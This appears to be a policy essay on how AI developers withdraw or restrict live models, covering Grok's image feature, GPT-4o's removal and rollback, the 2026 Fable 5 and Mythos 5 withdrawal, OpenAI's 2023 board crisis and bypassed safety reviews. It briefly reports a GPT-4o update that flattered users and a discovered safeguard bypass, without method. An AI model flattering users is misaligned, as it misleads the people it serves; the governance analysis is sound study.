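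Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X around 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). On 9 January, the Grok account announced that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images, presumably because people who had given their card details would be less likely to misuse the tool. But TechSpot (2026) pointed out that anyone could still make images for free in the separate Grok app.

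Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on Monday 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation. Two days later, X's safety team announced a second restriction, which barred everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). DW reported that X also blocked users from generating such images, but only in places "where it's illegal". On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that several reports suggested the editing ban was not yet working. Ofcom welcomed the measures but continued its investigation.

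The second restriction came at least 20 days after the images had begun to spread. In both episodes, Grok's output appeared publicly on a network owned by the same group of companies, so xAI could see it equally easily. xAI probably acted faster in July because a faulty update had made Grok behave in ways the company did not intend, and it lost nothing by removing the fault. In January, Grok was doing what users asked with a popular feature, and xAI had to decide to stop offering it.

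### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. It wanted to simplify the product by giving everyone the new model. GPT-4o stayed available through the API.

Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others had become attached to its warmth and said losing it was like losing a friend. Altman promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

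OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Some of them protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, one of the world's most widely used models, from its main product in a day, so the technical side of a withdrawal can be easy, but keeping the model offline was harder. The August removal was a product decision, and OpenAI lost little by reversing it. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it was dangerous, it would have had a stronger reason to hold out, but the same people would have been upset. Many might not have believed in the danger, especially if they had never seen the model do anything harmful. By February, most users had moved to newer models, and the protests were easier to withstand.

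### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest well-documented withdrawal of a frontier model was Anthropic's in June 2026, after a government order that the company thought was wrong. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

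On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models. President Trump had Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that export controls were coming. The letter that came late that afternoon barred only foreign nationals, but Amodei realised that in practice Anthropic would have to take the models offline. When he called Lutnick back that night, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

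Both models were offline by 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that ten days earlier Trump had signed an executive order on vetting advanced models before release, but that process was voluntary. The government used export controls to remove models that companies had already released.

Anthropic knew about the bypass before the government intervened and had left Fable 5 in service. It argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. Cybersecurity experts later supported Anthropic in an open letter. If they were right, leaving the model online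 was reasonable. The case shows how quickly Anthropic can withdraw a model, but the company did not choose to withdraw this one.

The government also controlled the models' return. The US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found its first changes inadequate. Anthropic said that researchers at the center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, since officials could think the safeguards strong and still want more. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal.

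Weeks before the June order, the government had also asked Anthropic to cut off one customer, a global telecommunications company with access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company quoted by Herrera and Nolan.

Anthropic has since proposed a faster way to respond to bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. In the most severe cases, such as attacks devastating a power grid, Anthropic would begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also planned a team to watch for reports around the clock, so in the hospital example somebody would read the first report on Saturday. Anthropic did not say who would confirm the severity,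 and a mitigation could be much milder than a withdrawal.

### The timings compared

The times in the table run from the launch of the model, feature or update, unless stated otherwise. "Not disclosed" means the company has not publicly identified who made the decision.

| Case | Launch | First known alarm | Action | Time to action | Announced by | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Within 24 hours | Withdrawal | About 16 hours | Microsoft | Not disclosed |
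| Galactica demo | 15 November 2022 | Soon after launch | Withdrawal of the demo; weights still available | 2 days | Meta's chief AI scientist | Not disclosed |
| Gemini's images of people | Start of February 2024 | About 20 February | Restriction, 22 February | About 3 weeks; about 2 days from the alarm | Google | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | Rollback, 28–29 April | 4 days from full deployment to completion | OpenAI and its chief executive | Not disclosed |
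| Grok's replies on X | 7 July 2025 | Morning of 8 July | Temporary withdrawal from one service | 16 hours | xAI | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 2024 | None; commercial decision | Withdrawal, 7 August 2025; soon reversed for subscribers; final on 13 February 2026 | No notice in August; 15 days' notice in 2026 | OpenAI and its chief executive | Not disclosed |
| Grok's images of real people | In use by 25 December 2025 | By 5 January 2026 | Restrictions, 9 and 14 January | At least 15 and 20 days | Grok's account and X's safety team | Not disclosed |
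| One Mythos customer | Spring 2026 | Not disclosed | Restriction | "Quickly" after the request | Nobody; the press reported it | Requested by the US government |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 11 June | Withdrawal, 12 June | 3 days; under 5 hours from the order | Anthropic | Ordered by the US government; who gave the instruction inside Anthropic not disclosed |

Where the timing is known, companies took between a few hours and about a day to withdraw or restrict a model once someone had decided to act. Most of the differences between cases arose before that decision, while people were noticing the problem, agreeing that it was serious, or hoping a smaller measure would be enough.

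### Did a board or trust ever give the order?

There is no public record of a board, a safety committee or a trust ordering the withdrawal of a live model. Executives, a chief scientist, spokespeople and product teams announced these decisions, so management or product staff probably gave every order that did not come from a government. This is an inference, because a company can announce a decision without revealing who made it. OpenAI, for example, wrote "we" throughout its account of the GPT-4o rollback.

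These cases provide little evidence about whether boards and trusts would be willing to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had special safety bodies above management, and few of the cases happened there. Two of those were OpenAI's commercial decisions about GPT-4o, and two followed requests or orders from the US government. The April 2025 update is the only other case in which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might have ordered a rollback for safety reasons. Management had finished the rollback within five days of starting to release the update, and the committee may have seen no need to intervene. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders could not learn from them whether it had privately pressed for the rollback.

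Speed is another reason directors do not appear in these cases. Tay, Galactica and the Grok account were offline before most boards would have met. The case of the Grok images is an exception, since xAI's directors had about three weeks to act. There is no sign that they did, and Elon Musk's control of the company would have made it hard for them to overrule him.

### What prompted companies to act

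In every case involving Tay, Galactica, Gemini and Grok, the public complained before the company acted. OpenAI was watching both its own data and users' reactions to the GPT-4o update, so it is hard to tell which led it to act. Its internal tests had missed the problem before launch, and the testers who sensed it had not stopped the release. Researchers at another company were the first to raise the alarm about Fable 5.

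Companies have also acted on their own monitoring, usually against particular users. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, who it believed were working for the Chinese state, using Claude to break into other organisations. It banned their accounts over about ten days as it identified them, and left the model in service for everyone else. This case resembles the attack on hospitals much more than an offensive chatbot does. The public learned of it only when Anthropic published a report in November.

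Public complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of danger. Anyone could see Tay's posts, but a hospital whose systems have failed may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. A model that helps someone make a weapon would produce no embarrassing posts. To detect those risks, the company would have to rely on its own monitoring or on a warning from outside researchers. As far as is publicly known, neither has yet led a company to withdraw a frontier model from the public on its own initiative.

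### Rollbacks that nobody hears about

That last point may partly reflect which cases become public. A company can restore the previous version of a model within a few hours without telling anyone, and users may notice only that the answers have changed slightly. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be subtle. If staff had noticed the flattery and reversed the update on the first night, there would probably have been no scandal or published account. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, but other companies may not have.

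Status pages reveal little. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported that the company was investigating a potential issue affecting three of its API services. The first notice gave no cause. The issue was most likely an ordinary technical fault, but outsiders would have seen much the same message if engineers had been urgently removing a dangerous update.

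The known cases are not a fair sample. They probably include too many slow responses, because a problem that a company fixes quickly is less likely to reach the press. They probably also include too few responses that began with internal monitoring, and too few restrictions on single customers, such as the telecommunications company that lost access to Mythos. Companies may withdraw live models for safety reasons more often and faster than the public record suggests. They could show whether this is so by publishing the number of emergency rollbacks and withdrawals each year, how long each took, and the job title of the person who ordered it. This would give attackers very little help.

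## Does the authority hold when executives, staff or investors resist?

As far as outsiders know, no board has ever ordered a live model withdrawn against its management's wishes. The closest test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but staff and Microsoft resisted. Altman was back on the fifth day, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

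### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. It had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year but had no seat on the board.

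On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They didn't need anyone else's consent. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how quickly the board came under pressure to reverse its decision. By Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire the two men to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including board member Ilya Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The threat was credible because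 Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them.

The board also lost the support of both people it chose to replace Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for two days and pushed for Altman's return. Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, took over on Sunday and threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

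OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. The firm also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board.

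### What would be different about withdrawing a model

The 2023 dispute was about trust in Altman rather than a particular model. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But in comments reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Toner said that Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the board could not know how well they worked. Taylor responded by citing the WilmerHale review. Both accounts could be right, because directors can lose confidence in what they are told about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

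An order to withdraw a model would probably meet less resistance from staff than the 2023 dismissal. Employees would keep their leader, their jobs and most of their work. The board would also have something specific to show them, such as records of an attack, whereas in 2023 it could not satisfy even the chief executive it had just appointed. Some evidence might be too dangerous to publish, but the board could still share it with senior staff.

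Withdrawing a model also requires fewer people to cooperate than replacing a company's leader. The 2023 board had to keep a company of 700 people running under a new leader. To take a model offline, a board would need one willing executive, a few engineers, and any cloud partners that serve the model. A withdrawal has some value even if the board later gives in. In the example of the Saturday attack on hospitals, four days offline would interrupt the attacks and might give engineers time to repair the safeguards.

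If the chief executive refuses to withdraw the model, the board's last resort is to dismiss them. It would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023, and would need a successor who agreed with the withdrawal and was ready to start that day. The appointments of Murati and Shear show the risk of choosing someone without first checking that they agree. At Anthropic, the founders' votes would also let a dismissed chief executive remain on the board.

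Money is another reason for staff to resist. Altman's 2023 dismissal coincided with a tender offer, which lets employees sell shares to investors, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Employees may have supported him for many reasons, but a lot of them also had money at stake. Withdrawing a company's main product shortly before a share sale would create a similar conflict.

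Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it influenced the outcome of Sam Altman's firing by offering jobs to people the company needed. A large investor or cloud partner could do the same. Users can also apply pressure, as they did when their protests helped bring back GPT-4o in August 2025.

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, even though the later investigation confirmed that they had acted within their powers. This may be the most lasting lesson, because any director who considers overruling a popular chief executive will probably remember it.

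### Testimony about bypassed reviews

Executives can also avoid a confrontation with a safety body by not giving it anything to decide. Two accounts of this emerged at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, both about the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft.

The two companies set up the joint board's processes in 2021, Microsoft (2023) told the British government. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff documented the risks, tests and safeguards, and the joint board examined these records. It reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did its own safety review of each product that used the model.

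Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because more powerful models would need a process that people reliably followed.

Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, also described the Indian test in an August 2024 letter to Altman. They dated it to 2022 and wrote that Microsoft at first denied it, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. McCauley reportedly learned of the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

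If that account is right, OpenAI's partner bypassed a review that both companies had agreed to. A partner that can deploy a model without permission can probably also keep it in service after the developer asks for its removal, at least until lawyers become involved.

In a video deposition, Mira Murati said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No" (*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). Asked whether she had found Altman candid by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

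The testimony does not settle whether Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended. According to Piedmont Exedra's trial coverage, Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume that he had. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was answering a hypothetical question, his reply is not evidence that the model went without a review.

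The defence challenged the witnesses more than the individual incidents. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI's safety approach was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, though she called this a "speculative opinion". Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor. Murati's evidence had a separate weakness, because she had complained about Altman's leadership and then worked to reinstate him. Field (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her documents "mostly confuse her own story".

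The trial did not resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

Campbell's account is stronger because Microsoft eventually confirmed the Indian test. Murati's is sworn testimony from someone who took part in the conversation, but its importance depends partly on what happened to the model afterwards. Both accounts concern new releases, where a rule required someone to ask for a review. There may be no such rule for a live model that becomes dangerous.

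A company could make a review harder to bypass by accepting an exemption only if the review body itself had confirmed it in writing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can now decide whether the Preparedness Framework applies to a borderline model, which is a partial step towards this, but somebody still has to tell the group that the model exists.

### What a withdrawal would cost

An executive who resists a withdrawal may simply be looking at the cost. Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of its size. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Suppose that Anthropic withdraws one popular model, and assume that:

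- the model brings in 40% of revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration
- revenue arrives evenly over the quarter's 92 days and does not grow
- customers pay nothing for the model while it is offline
- the company's costs stay the same, and it pays no compensation.

The model then earns about $74 million a day ($17 billion × 0.40 ÷ 92). The loss depends on how many customers switch to another of Anthropic's models in the meantime.

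| What customers do | Loss over 7 days | Loss over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None switch to another Anthropic model | $517 million | $6.7 billion |
| Enough switch to preserve half the revenue | $259 million | $3.3 billion |

Anthropic's operating loss for the whole quarter was $567 million, so a week offline could nearly double it. But the company could survive even the longer withdrawal, because $6.7 billion is about 8% of the $81.3 billion it raised from its share offering in November.

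The indirect costs could be much larger. If a tenth of the model's revenue never came back, Anthropic would lose another $2.7 billion a year. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would erase $15 billion, more than twice the revenue lost in 90 days. Executives and employees who own shares would bear part of that loss.

The cost also has to be compared with the harm a withdrawal might prevent. A week's withdrawal at $517 million would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.26% chance of preventing a $200 billion disaster, which is in the range that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. For a $1 billion disaster, the chance would have to be above about 52%. This comparison ignores deaths and injuries, as well as losses to customers who depend on the model. Still, it suggests why a company should withdraw a model on slight evidence of an enormous danger but might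 reasonably try a restriction first when the likely harm is smaller.

When a company pauses or withdraws a model, it bears most of the cost, but most of the benefit goes to people outside it. An executive who considers only the company's finances will therefore act too late.

### Authority to stop, and authority to restart

In an article about Anthropic's share offering, Sharma proposed three conditions for an effective pause: explicit authority, enough money to sustain the pause, and consequences for bypassing the rules. Sharma was writing mainly about delaying launches, but all three conditions also apply to deployed models.

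To make the authority explicit, Sharma would have companies name who holds it in a policy and also specify what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work resumes. Under such a rule, the engineer in the hospital example would not have to decide on a Saturday morning whether the evidence justified a pause.

The main objection is that a company can interpret or rewrite its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its written pledge to withdraw inadequately protected models. A fixed trigger may also fail to cover a danger that nobody predicted. A company can address this by letting someone act on their own judgement as well, as some older industries do in emergencies.

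Three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, US federal regulators required offshore oil and gas operators to give everyone working on their facilities, including contractors, "stop work authority". Anyone may stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Those told to stop must do so immediately, and the operator may not punish the person who told them to. Work resumes only when a designated person decides that the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing.

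Many people can therefore stop work that only one person can restart. An AI company could do the same by letting any engineer on emergency duty take a model offline and requiring a senior safety officer to approve its return. The engineer would no longer have to reach the chief executive first, and the model would stay offline if the safety officer could not be reached.

False alarms are a more serious objection for AI than for drilling. A worker on a rig can often see the hazard, and stopping affects one site. An engineer at an AI company may have only a few ambiguous records, and withdrawing a model could affect millions of people. An angry employee, or an attacker who had stolen an engineer's account, could also misuse the authority.

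A company could reduce these risks by giving the authority only to staff on emergency duty, requiring a second engineer to confirm the order, and having a senior officer review it within an hour. On the assumptions above, an hour offline would cost about $3 million in revenue. Ten false alarms of that length would cost about $31 million, less than 0.2% of the quarter's revenue. The company could afford that, though customers who need a reliable service might not tolerate ten interruptions in three months.

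Staff may also be reluctant to use the authority. Company policy gave workers on the Deepwater Horizon the right to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it in time to prevent the explosion. An engineer who expects colleagues to blame them for an expensive false alarm will hesitate too. Drills would help, and so would managers who thank people for stopping a model in good faith, even when the decision turns out to be wrong.

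### Money to sustain a pause

Sharma's second condition is that the chief financial officer should model a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch. The exercise would cover which computing bills continue, what the company owes customers, and how the delay affects cash, investor forecasts and employees' pay. Sharma calls the 90 days a stress test, not a standard for every company.

Companies would benefit from calculating in advance what it would cost to pause a live model, because fixed costs continue while the revenue stops. When it filed its third-quarter figures, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It may be able to use some idle computing capacity for research or other models, but it has to pay for that capacity either way. A company that has done the calculation is less likely to discover during an emergency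 that it can't afford to stop.

But a reserve only replaces lost revenue. It does not bring back customers who have moved to a competitor or keep the company from falling behind in developing better models. Executives could accept that they have enough money for a 90-day withdrawal and still strongly oppose it. Sharma's point about pay may therefore matter more than the reserve. If bonuses depend on sales of the model, the people deciding whether to withdraw it have a personal reason to wait. The board could exclude the effects of a safety withdrawal from their sales targets.

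### Consequences, and a committee required by law

The third condition concerns managers who ignore the rules. Sharma wants prompt reports to the responsible board committee, a plan to correct what went wrong, and clear consequences for an unauthorised override. Business customers could add pressure by negotiating for notice when a company weakens its promised protections, and for the right to end the contract.

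These consequences are hardest to impose on the chief executive, because only the board can do it. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave and he was reinstated within days. Severe penalties could also backfire. If overriding a pause might end an executive's career, the executive may leave a useful model offline long after the alarm has clearly proved false. Withholding a fixed share of the year's bonus would be easier than dismissal and less likely to cause a revolt.

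Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. A controlling shareholder could simply abolish a committee that the company created voluntarily, but not one that the law requires.

The main objection is that a committee can exist without much power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a launch, but it is unclear whether it can order a live model withdrawn. A legal requirement would need to give the committee that power explicitly, along with its own staff and direct access to incident reports. Otherwise it would depend on management for information, which was McCauley's complaint about the old OpenAI board. She testified that the directors were not confident enough in what they were told to make informed decisions. A controlling shareholder could still choose the committee's members.

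The law's effect would also depend on which companies it covered. A rule for startups might not cover Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Company law in the United States is mostly state law, so if only Delaware changed its rules, a company could avoid them by incorporating in another state.

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, came to doubt that any internal arrangement would be enough. In 2024 they wrote that self-governance mechanisms like OpenAI's "will not suffice" (quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). At the trial, McCauley argued for stronger government regulation, calling it "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive. Their experience gives this view some weight as evidence that a board can lose such a dispute. It is weaker evidence that every board will, because it comes from a single company whose board had prepared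 badly.

### Users who depend on the model

Some resistance to a withdrawal is justified. A hospital may be using the model to summarise patients' records while attackers are using it to break into other hospitals. The proposal *Deployment corrections* addresses this problem more directly than the other remedies. It treats a withdrawal as something a company prepares for, carries out and learns from, much as security teams handle a cyberattack.

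O'Brien and colleagues' main recommendations to developers are to keep control over access to the model, maintain a dedicated team to plan and carry out corrections, and agree with customers in advance that the company may restrict or withdraw the model. They also want companies, regulators and standards bodies to develop a common approach. The agreement with customers would remove one excuse for delay, since nobody would need to check whether the contracts allowed a withdrawal.

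A contract can settle who is responsible for the disruption, but it does not help a patient whose hospital loses a tool it relies on. Frequent false alarms would make this worse, and customers might move to a less careful company or to a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw, which could increase the risk to the public.

A better protection is a fallback that customers have already tested. The company could keep an older, safer model ready to take over the most important tasks, and hospitals could practise working with that model or with none. This would cost money, and the older model might have the same fault or be too weak for some jobs. The company could also exempt a few critical customers from a withdrawal while it investigated, if it could verify their identities and monitor their use closely. Customers with a working alternative would also have less reason to press the company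 to put a dangerous model back online.
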